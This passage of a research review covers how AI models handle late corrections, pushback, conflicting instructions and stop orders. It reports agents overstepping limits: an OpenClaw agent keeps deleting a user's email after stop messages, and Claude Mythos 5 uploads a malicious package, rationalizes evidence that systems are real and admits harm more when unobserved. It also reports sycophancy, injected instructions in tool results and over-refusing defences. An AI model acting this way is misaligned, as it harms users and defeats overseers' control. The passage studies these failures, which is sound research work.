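In the second run, the model generates the rest of its reasoning, $r'_{X:}$, and an answer, $a'$, with the original question and all its earlier reasoning still in context.

The main tests used three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics), AIME (an American mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Wu and colleagues created the updates by having GPT-5 alter each problem and then write a message that restored the original. One altered problem is to find the smallest possible perimeter of a triangle with two sides of length 10 and a third side of prime length, which is 22. The update changes the two equal sides to length 8, allows the third to be any whole number, and changes the goal to finding the greatest perimeter,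 which is 31.

Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late in the reasoning. Waiting for the end of a paragraph before interrupting made little difference. Without the update, almost none of the models' answers matched the original ones, so the models hadn't simply memorized the original problems.

The triangle example shows how drastic these updates could be. GPT-5 was told to change at least four details of each mathematics problem where possible, so a late update could make nearly all the earlier reasoning useless. Someone who corrects a single number might see a smaller drop.

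### Doubting the update

In one of the programming problems, a jury gives each band a score in the range $[0,y]$. The update changes the range to $[1,y]$, which leaves $y$ possible scores instead of $y+1$. One model quoted the update correctly and worked out the new number of scores. But its reasoning kept returning to the original problem, which still gave the range as $[0,y]$, and to the question of which range was right.

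Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt. They attribute about 80% of the errors to it when updates are inserted 30% of the way through the reasoning. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' in 44 of 50 cases. Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in programming, and GPT-OSS showed much less of it than the other models.

The update had clearly reached the model, so the failure is mainly that the model didn't accept it. Rereading the problem usually helps a model catch its own mistakes, but here it leads back to the outdated range. Some caution is also reasonable, since the update appeared inside the model's own reasoning, where users can't normally write. However, the start of the prompt had instructed the model to expect updates there and to use them.

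Doubt doesn't always do harm. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that expressions of doubt become more common right after someone inserts text into a model's reasoning, then return to their usual level within about five sentences. These expressions were slightly more common when the model later reached the right answer. Wu and colleagues looked for doubt only in failed runs, so their 80% figure doesn't show that doubt caused the failures.

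Wu and colleagues followed the update with a short text in the model's own voice, including the sentence "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." This eliminated the performance loss on GSM8K and MATH-500, and a paraphrase worked about as well. The models could therefore solve the easier problems once they accepted the update. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, the text recovered only part of the loss, perhaps because the models had more old conclusions to undo.

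The added text also told the model to revise its reasoning, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the confirmation. Nobody had verified the updates, so the same words might make a model accept a false one, but the experiments included only useful updates.

A user's message would more naturally come in its own turn, after the program has closed the model's reasoning. This worked better than inserting the update alone into the reasoning, but slightly worse than inserting it with the confirming text. The difference was largest for Magistral on the two easier sets of mathematics problems. Both Magistral and Qwen3, which supports only one block of reasoning per reply, often got the format wrong after such a message, so part of the difference may come from a format the models weren't trained for.

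When the update came with the confirming text, continuing usually took fewer tokens than starting again. GPT-OSS did best on the programming problems. Its accuracy there was about the same wherever the update came, and its total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the usual length. Starting again after 90% of the reasoning would bring the total to about 190%.

Larger models also had trouble with updates. GPT-OSS-120B showed self-doubt, although the confirming text affected it less. Outsiders can't edit the reasoning of the leading commercial models, so Wu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4 Mini's built-in reasoning and had it reason in its visible answer. It made the same kinds of error, but it performs far below its normal level in this setup, and the result is weak evidence of how it handles interruptions in ordinary use.

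### Leaked reasoning and panic

Wu and colleagues also interrupted models without changing the problem. When they cut off the reasoning and required an answer, the models often kept reasoning in the answer, which could make it up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, some of this reasoning appeared as code comments. An order to stop reasoning may therefore only move the reasoning into the answer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found signs of continued reasoning in newer open models too, in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after early stops and about a fifth of those from a small Gemma 4 model.

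If the message instead asked the model to hurry, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and answered wrongly, which Wu and colleagues call panic. Panic lowered accuracy by up to 30% on the harder tasks. In one example, GPT-OSS had correctly worked out that 115 of 210 possible lottery draws win a prize and that one wins the grand prize. The chance of winning the grand prize given a prize is therefore 1 in 115, but after the request to hurry, the model answered 1 in 105. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of cases, compared with 30.7% for the 20-billion-parameter version.

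### Redirecting a web agent

An agent's earlier steps also leave traces outside its context. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. They ran each agent on an initial request, replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted a message from the user and let it continue. The message added a missing detail, revised a wrong one or retracted an unnecessary one. In all three cases, the initial request and the message together meant the same as the original task, so the right answer was the same.

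For comparison, Zou and colleagues also ran each agent without the message but judged it by the final request. This shows how often an agent would have succeeded without learning of the change. The table gives the success rates without and with the message, calculated from their counts of successful runs.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
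| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

The agents quickly used the messages. For additions, Opus had succeeded on about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions of the message and on about 55% within 30. Its final success rates were similar for all three types of message, although a revision makes part of the request obsolete and an addition doesn't. The success rate for retractions is less impressive than it looks, because Opus got 30% of those tasks right without the message that the user had dropped a requirement. Many of the retractions apparently weren't necessary for the right answer, although every message was supposed to be.

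The comparison without the message gives only a lower bound on success. No agent received the complete request at the start, so the results don't show how many failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the tasks. Opus did no worse with later interruptions, succeeding on 47% of tasks when the message came after 20% of its actions and 57% when it came after 80%. This differs from the results for reasoning models, perhaps because a message that adds a detail can leave most of an agent's earlier work usable.

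An agent may understand a correction and still fail because a web form still contains the old request. In one task, the user wanted to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent had already entered a starting point on the map site and clicked "Go" when the user asked it to start from Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the site calculate the route again.

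### Coding agents of late 2026

Unfinished code can likewise reflect a request the user has since changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a user who corrects an assumption after the agent has started working. The correction is in the transcript, but the plan, the choice of files and the partial code still follow the earlier assumption, so each later fix builds on the misunderstanding.

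Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, tested much newer models on changes of this kind. They saved an agent's state partway through a programming task and continued from it twice, once without any change and once after changing something relevant. The 120 scenarios include revised goals and corrective feedback, but also edits by other programmers, restarted programs and outdated test results. Each change could come at nine different points. All 17 systems did worse after a change, including the four with the highest scores:

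| System | Success without a change | Success after a change | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 23.9% |

Both runs start from the same saved state, which allows the comparison that InterruptBench lacks. But the gap between them reflects the grading as well as how well agents respond to a change. A run succeeds only if it passes every check, and runs with a change face extra ones, such as whether the agent looked at the current state before editing anything. All 17 systems scored zero on two of the 12 kinds of change, which suggests that some of these checks are very strict.

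The individual cases are mixed. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 39 original tests but deleted a function that another programmer had just added, a real failure to respect a change. In another, it made the requested correction but failed partly because it had also added a test outside the files it was allowed to edit.

Some evidence suggests that old text contributes to the failures. For five of the systems, Huang and colleagues added a notice of the change, then added a refreshed view of the current state, and then removed the dialogue from before the change. Together, these steps added 6.0 to 8.7 percentage points to the share of cases in which both runs succeeded. Removing the old dialogue gave the largest gain in four of the five systems, but this step came last and may have worked only because the agent already had the refreshed view. Even with all three steps, no agent succeeded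 in both runs more than 17.5% of the time.

The timing of a change affected systems differently. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in both runs 20 percentage points less often when the change came at one of the three latest points than at one of the three earliest. For Claude Fable 5.1 the drop was 15 percentage points, while some weaker open models did slightly better with late changes. Results also varied in *SWE-Touch* (2026), in which users edit the code while an agent works on it. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points on one set of long programming tasks and none on another.

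Agents also have to recognize late information that they should ignore. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied nine agents that gave parts of a task to other agents and received the results while still working. In one task, an old price offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement for $42, and the agent should keep the agreement. The agents completed 26.0% of the tasks when results arrived one by one and 29.7% when they arrived together at the end. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every result improved their handling of new results by only 2.6 to 3.5 points out of 100.

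An interruption can also make an agent neglect a requirement that still holds. In a case from *Switch-SWE* (2026), a coding agent left one task for another and came back to find a new requirement. It implemented the new requirement but not an earlier one, which it had assumed was already in place. Its code passed its own tests but failed the hidden tests.

### Training for interruptions

Wu and colleagues didn't train any models, but they propose training as the next step. Developers could interrupt a model during training, reward right answers and penalize leaked reasoning, panic and self-doubt. Tests of this idea are hard to find. The closest results come from Tack and colleagues, who found that a short period of training helped a small model follow mathematics requests that changed between replies.

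Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, do train agents to handle interruptions, but for a narrower purpose. Their agents run a series of errands in simulated buildings, which an urgent task can interrupt. The training teaches an agent to find its next target again from wherever the urgent task has left it. The agent always completes its current errand before switching, so the study doesn't test whether it can stop partway through an action.

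### Actions completed before the message arrives

If an agent has already emailed invitations for Thursday, correcting the date in its context won't change what the recipients have read. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore divides an agent's state at time $t$ into two parts, $(E_t,W_t)$. $E_t$ is the agent's context, and a program can always restore an earlier version by cutting off the later text. $W_t$ is what the agent has changed in the outside world, and how much of that can be undone depends on the action.

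Reading a calendar changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. If an agent sends a mistaken invitation, it can send a cancellation, which corrects the error without erasing the first email. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls actions like sending the invitation compensatable and distinguishes them from irreversible ones, such as deleting an account's archive or settling a payment. When an action is irreversible, the timing of an order to stop matters a great deal. If the order has to wait until a tool call has made a payment, it arrives too late, even if the model would have obeyed it.

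Two of the SWE-Shift scenarios test what an agent does when a cancellation arrives after an external change has gone through. In both, GPT-5.6 Sol read the cancellation, found the completed change, reversed it and confirmed that the reversal had worked. It still failed both scenarios because other checks on the code and files didn't pass. In one, it stopped without editing the code. Reversing the external change hadn't affected the files, and the evaluation found that they still contained part of the cancelled work or some other unwanted edit.

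An agent program can show these limits to the user. *Task-State Governance* describes a system that records completed actions and uses the record to plan how to reverse them. Before a user undoes anything, the system shows which steps it can restore and which it can't automatically reverse, so that a payment doesn't appear to be undone when the money has already been sent.

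## When does a late instruction override an earlier one, and when should it?

A late message can also have too much influence. Suppose an assistant has correctly said that the meeting is on Monday, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." The reply contains no new information about the date, yet the assistant may apologize and name another day. An instruction inside a web page also comes late in the context, and a model that gives late text too much weight may obey it. Training models to follow late text more readily could help with genuine corrections but also make these errors more common.

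### Yielding to pushback

Models sometimes change an answer because someone asks again, so a test of how they respond to pushback needs a control. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with 11 commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each conversation contained a question, the model's answer, a line of disagreement from the user and a request to answer again. The control left out only the line of disagreement.

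Six of the models answered arithmetic questions. When the user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated. It wrote out its working in 15% of control replies but in 70% to 91% of replies to four of the six polite forms of disagreement, and 85% to 94% of those recalculations reached the right answer. It was far more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting changed answers alone would not show this difference.

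How the user disagreed also mattered. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user asserted the opposite, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the verdict. For Haiku, the increase was 13 points after an assertion and 22 after mild questioning. The rate for Claude Opus 5 hardly changed. Nine of the 11 models ran with little or no reasoning, which may make them seem easier to sway than they are in ordinary use. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a challenge with no new information can lead a model to correct itself if it can reason before it answers.

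The newest commercial models resist pushback well in at least one setting. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering problems, a student insists that correct work is wrong. GPT-6 Astra correctly confirmed the work in 96.5% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 56.5%. Some of the weaker models' errors come from problems they couldn't solve anyway. Because the work is the student's, the test doesn't measure how firmly a model defends its own answers.

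Small models respond worse to pushback than larger ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that pushback turned 42% and 43% of two models' right answers into wrong ones, but corrected only 13% and 14% of their wrong answers. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the two rates became about equal once models reached 7 to 8 billion parameters. Size is only part of the explanation. When users argued for a wrong answer in *Who Flips?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3% of its right answers, while Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5%. Making the arguments longer changed each model's rate by at most 10.5 percentage points.

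### Two conflicting instructions in one prompt

Late text can dispute a claim, as pushback does, or conflict with an earlier instruction. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested which instruction a model follows when it can't follow both. For example, one line might require field names like "accountName" and another names like "account_name". They kept the wording the same and varied the order of the lines, whether the lines shared a message, and who appeared to have sent them. They tested 14 open models, 12 of them both with and without reasoning.

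When both lines were in one message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, counting only replies that followed one of the two. When the lines came in separate messages, the first won only 23% to 63% of the time. The models also differed in how they treated the system message, where the operator of an application puts its instructions (called the developer message in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open models):

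| Model family | Later of two messages wins (neither from the operator) | Operator's instruction wins when it comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

Qwen 3 mostly followed the later message, whereas gpt-oss mostly followed the operator. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by source, which may explain the difference. But the gpt-oss models often took no action, and when Laddha and colleagues included those replies, the smaller model followed the operator's instruction only 35% of the time and the larger one 51%.

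In the example the paper prints, the lines contradict each other and none is marked as replacing another. A user who writes "Correction" gives the model more evidence of which line to follow. Qwen 3 followed the later line 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both lines came before the task, perhaps because a line after the task looks more like a correction. Whichever line the models followed, at most 2.9% of replies mentioned the conflict, so a user would rarely learn that the model had dropped an instruction.

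Other tests give mixed results on which position takes priority. In *ConInstruct* (2025), models more often followed the later of two conflicting requirements within a single instruction, the opposite of what Laddha and colleagues found. *Harness-IF* (2026) compared instructions from different parts of coding agents' prompts. The user's message came last in the prompt but only tied for highest priority with the system prompt and the project files. That comparison used just four pairs of conflicting instructions and nine older models.

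*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions began with an order to read a reference file. A line further down said not to use file tools if none were available, but two of four test cases still failed. All four succeeded once the exception was at the top with a statement that it took priority. The paper attributes the failures to the agent starting the tool call before it reached the exception. But a causal model processes its whole prompt before it acts, so if both lines were in the prompt, the exception was already in context. The statement of priority may have mattered as much as the move.

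### Authority

Whether a late instruction should override an earlier one depends on who wrote it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel in Boston, and a later sentence says to book one in Chicago instead. If the user wrote that sentence, the assistant should normally follow it. If it appears on a web page that the assistant opened during the search, it has no authority to change the booking. A model that always followed the first instruction, or always followed the last, would get one of these cases wrong.

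AI companies handle conflicting instructions with an instruction hierarchy, such as the ranking by source in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking the chain of command, in which every instruction has an authority level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, lists the levels from highest to lowest as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. Within a level, explicit instructions outrank implicit ones, and later instructions outrank earlier ones only if that rule doesn't settle the conflict.

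Tool results have little authority of their own. Under the first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models were to treat instructions inside tool outputs as information by default. OpenAI's *Instruction hierarchy challenge* reports that training models to rank instructions by trust made them better at resisting instructions embedded in tool outputs.

Anthropic distinguishes three "principals" whose instructions Claude should consider: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes factors that Claude should weigh, and relies less on fixed rules.

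Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, express the hierarchy formally. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be all the instructions in the context and $\ell_i$ the authority level of instruction $i$. The instructions that the model should follow are

$$\mathcal{A}=\mathcal{I}\setminus\{\,i\in\mathcal{I}:\ \text{some } j\in\mathcal{I}\text{ has }\ell_j\succ\ell_i\text{ and conflicts with }i\,\}$$

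Under this formula, an instruction counts unless it conflicts with one of higher authority. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, conversation history and tool results. If a user's earlier messages count as history, a new request outranks an old one and can replace it. But two conflicting lines in the same system message would both remain in $\mathcal{A}$, so the formula needs another rule for them, such as OpenAI's preference for the later one.

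The same late text can be an instruction in one conversation and information in another. In an example from Kariyappa and Suh, the system message forbids sharing project details with outsiders, and an outsider's email asks when the next model will be released. The question is something to report if the user wants a summary of new emails, but it becomes a request the assistant has to refuse if the user wants the assistant to answer them.

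Models should treat facts in tool results differently from instructions in them. If the company calendar shows that the meeting has moved to Monday, the assistant should use the new date, even though it shouldn't take orders from a calendar entry. A model that ignored everything in tool results would be safe from injected instructions but would miss many genuine corrections.

### Identifying, resolving and carrying out

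A model may fail to follow the hierarchy because it overlooks an instruction, prioritizes the wrong one, or decides correctly but doesn't act on the decision. Kariyappa and Suh examined the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find which of these failures happened first. They put a system instruction at the start of a conversation and a conflicting user request at the end, with zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges in between. The model was always supposed to follow the system instruction.

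Failures generally became more common as the distance grew. On rules about an answer's form, such as length or capitalization, Qwen at first mostly noticed both instructions but prioritized the wrong one. In longer conversations, its reasoning increasingly omitted or misstated the system instruction. Sonnet's failures on safety tasks came mainly at the last step. In one such failure, a model noted in its reasoning that a protected word must not appear in the answer, then included the word anyway.

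Models could still find the earlier instruction despite the distance. In a separate test, the system message told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user later asked for French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one unrelated exchange and never after eight. But when asked directly whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it answered correctly almost every time. This resembles the errors in which a model gave an old value although its hidden states still contained the current one. Having models check and rewrite their drafts reduced failures on rules about form by 81% to 99%, but increased median response time by 48%.

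*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, a follow-up from October 2026, used conflicts between whole tasks. Eight of nine models failed most often at carrying out the decision, which accounted for 97.5% of failures in Qwen3.6-27B. The exception was Gemma4-12B, which most often failed to identify the tasks or their inputs. A response counted as a success only if it matched the complete target, so some of these failures may be small slips in otherwise correct responses.

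In the conflicts Kariyappa and Suh use, the model should always follow the earlier message over the later one. A model could therefore do well by favouring early text, but this would also make it ignore users who change their minds.

### Instructions against an established pattern

A pattern in the model's own replies can also override an earlier instruction. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told models to answer every question in a certain way, then inserted 1 to 50 assistant replies that didn't follow the instruction. In one test, the user asked for the answer "USA" to every question, but all the inserted replies said "EU". In other tests, the inserted replies varied, such as translations into French when the user had asked for Russian. The table shows how often some of the 13 models, and one with reasoning switched on, followed the instruction on the next question,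 averaged over 12 conversation lengths.

| Model | Fixed answers | Varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

The range of 1% to 99% thus applies only to fixed answers, which are the easiest to copy. For varied answers, the 13 models ranged from 4% to 70%. Further tests on three models suggest that variety in the replies helped more than having to engage with the question. The instruction's content also mattered. Opus followed instructions that fitted its training, such as always saying "I love being helpful", 87% of the time, but followed the reverse instruction 6% of the time.

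The instruction was in the first user message, before all the contrary replies, so the study shows that later behaviour can override an early instruction. It doesn't test a late instruction. If a user wrote "Answer in Russian from now on" after 50 French replies, the instruction would be closer to the answer and would clearly refer to the existing pattern. It might work much better, although the 50 examples would still push the model towards French. As in some tests of changed requests, the user in the study never objected to the model's replies.

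### Training models to resist late text

Training a model to withstand pushback can make it ignore evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to keep their correct answers when users disagreed. On one set of fact-checking questions, the training made Llama-3.1-8B abandon correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also made the model correct wrong answers 54 points less often when given a reference note with the evidence. On another set of questions, the same training improved both behaviours. Training Llama-3.1-8B on both user disagreement and corrective evidence worked better, improving both behaviours on three of four question sets, though results for the other models were more mixed.

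*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) likewise reports that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of users' valid corrections. The users in that test said they weren't sure, so there was some reason to doubt the corrections.

Deference to users and responsiveness to other sources seem to share part of their mechanism. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) removed 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, from each of two small models. They had chosen the weights only to reduce deference to users, but the models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results.

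They found a similar connection in larger models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were right, so a model that accepted all of those and no others would have an adoption rate of 50%. These averages show how easily each model changes its answer, but they are a poor measure of how well it tells good suggestions from bad ones.

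Training against injected instructions may have a similar side effect. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two harmless questions in one prompt. After one kind of defensive training, Llama-3's refusals of the second question rose from 4% to 90% on a broad knowledge test, while refusals of the first rose only from 0.5% to 6%. The model had apparently learned to reject text because it came later. In an example from *RAISED* (2026), a defended agent retrieved a verification code for a password change the user had authorized, then stopped and asked the user for the code.

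Such training could plausibly also make models distrust genuine corrections, especially since some reasoning models already doubt real updates inserted into their reasoning. Neither result establishes this, however, because Li and colleagues tested unrelated questions and the password example involved no correction. The side effects may also depend on the training method, since the method proposed in *RAISED* succeeded on the tasks where the other defences had failed.

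## What follows for oversight messages and for reading agent transcripts?

People send oversight messages to working agents to stop, correct, warn or restrict them. These messages can fail at the same four points as a correction to a meeting date: delivery, acceptance, selection of the newer instruction, and revision of plans that depended on the older one. If each step works 95% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, the message takes effect only about 81% of the time ($0.95^4 \approx 0.81$).

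An order to stop requires the least of a model, which only has to stop making tool calls and doesn't need to work out which of its conclusions still hold. A withdrawn permission requires more. If a user allows an agent to send emails and later takes this back, the approval stays in the context, and the agent has to disregard it and drop every plan that includes an email. A warning such as "the database you are editing is the live one" is the closest to late recontextualization, because it changes what the agent's earlier steps mean. A reminder only repeats a rule closer to the next action and doesn't change anything about earlier text.

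These differences are partly extrapolated from simpler tasks. Models sometimes use an old value after it has been updated, which suggests that a withdrawn permission could keep some influence, especially if the agent's own notes repeat it. But the tests that showed these errors asked about things like diets and learning styles. InterruptBench is closer to real oversight, and its web agents handled additions, revisions and retractions about equally well. However, none of its messages told an agent to stop.

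### How a message reaches a working agent

An agent program runs in a loop. It sends the context to the model, the model writes a request for a tool, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model can read a new message only when the program next sends it the context.

OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a documentation page for the agent program of that name, describes four ways to handle a message that arrives during a run:

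| Setting | What the program does with the message |
|---|---|
| Steer (the default) | Adds it to the context before the model's next decision |
| Followup | Holds it until the run ends, then starts a new turn |
| Collect | Holds it until the run ends and combines it with other waiting messages where possible |
| Interrupt | Aborts the run and starts on the newest message |

Even with steering, tools that are already running finish first. If the model requested several actions in sequence, the program can skip those it hasn't started. If the model requested them in parallel, they all go ahead, so a message saying "don't delete anything" could arrive during ten parallel deletions and prevent none of them. If the active run can't accept steering, a message waits until the run is over.

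Other products offer a similar choice, but their defaults differ. According to Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*, its coding agent normally receives a new message during its current turn, but users can choose to save the message for the next turn. GitHub's development kit for Copilot makes messages wait by default. The same order to stop could therefore reach one agent between two steps and another only after it has finished the work.

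### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to take no action until she said so. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's AI incident entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. She called the incident a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*.

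Two separate things went wrong. Yue explains, in an account reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program replaces earlier parts of the context with a shorter version, and her instruction was lost. If so, the model couldn't follow the rule because it no longer had it. Removing old text is one remedy for failures of late recontextualization, but this case shows that it can also remove rules that still apply. The case isn't itself such a failure, because nothing outdated kept its influence.

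The second failure concerns the messages Yue sent after the deletions had begun. According to Willison's description of her screenshot, she asked at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one, labelled a "nuclear option", to delete everything before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

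The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, describes the agent as ignoring her commands. That wording suggests the model read them, which the screenshot doesn't establish. Her messages could have stopped the agent in two ways. The program could have recognised them as stop commands and ended the run itself, or it could have passed them to the model, which could then have obeyed.

The program probably didn't recognise Yue's orders. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a code change, shows that the program had previously reacted only to the command "/stop" and six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". It compared the whole message with this list, so "stop" on its own would have ended the run but "STOP OPENCLAW" would not. None of the messages in the screenshot matched. The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything",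 and the notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) also list "do not do that". All three of her orders are now on the list, so her case very likely prompted the change.

The model may not have received the messages during the deletions either. A copy of OpenClaw's January 2026 documentation, kept by an offshoot called openskynet, lists "collect" as the default setting, and OpenClaw (2026) made steering the default only in version 2026.4.29. If Yue's agent used the default setting in February, her messages would have waited until the run was over. This would also explain why the agent kept working after she asked what it was doing.

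However, it's unclear which version and settings Yue used. If she had turned on steering, the model could have received her messages between two commands and carried on anyway. A log of what the program sent to the model would show whether this happened. Without one, the case shows that someone directing an agent through a chat window can lose control of it, but it isn't evidence of how models respond to orders to stop.

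### Models told that they were in a simulation

In another set of incidents, the late information clearly reached the models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

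The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It reached the real internet at about its 30th action and soon decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It succeeded at about its 1,400th action. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling the environment a simulation. For example, after noticing bot protection that seemed to belong to the real internet, it concluded at the next step that the internet was probably simulated.

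Mythos 5 could interpret such evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reached that conclusion only three times, for about 1% of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer the question, whereas the original reasoning didn't address it for 27% of the actions. But for the remaining 72%, the model treated the results as part of the simulation.

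This may be a case of late recontextualization. The claim that there was no internet came first, and the model processed every later result with that claim in its context. To see the truth, it had to use later results to reject the claim and reinterpret its earlier actions. In its reasoning at 234 actions, the model also mentioned the simulation, and later positions could attend to those statements as long as they remained in the context. This resembles a conversation that repeats an old value many times, although the evidence here was mixed with a long and difficult task.

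The change in the model's answers over time partly fits this reading. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to the malicious package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15%. The opening claim was there all along, so it can't explain the fall by itself, but the growing record of the model's own work might. The effects of compaction don't clearly support this reading. The second compaction may have removed some of the misleading text, and the figure rose from near zero to about 40% after it, but the figure had fallen after the first.

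Anthropic instead attributes the incident to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task when this could cause harm. Its experiments give this explanation considerable support. When the researchers added signs that the system was real just before the model committed to the package, the share of continuations that mentioned that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs.

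Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that the operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Failure to update alone would not explain this difference. When it had admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

The model's activations don't show which of the two explanations is right. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning mentioned a simulation, the description indicated that the environment was real. This resembles models that give an old value while their hidden states contain the current one, but it would also fit a model that was rationalizing. The tool sometimes invents things, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence for either a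 mismatch or doubt.

Both explanations may be partly right, since a model inclined to continue could use an outdated claim as its justification. Running the same exercise without the opening claim would help distinguish the two. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems that it took to be part of the exercise, although its reasoning never described the environment as simulated. This suggests that the idea of a simulation isn't essential.

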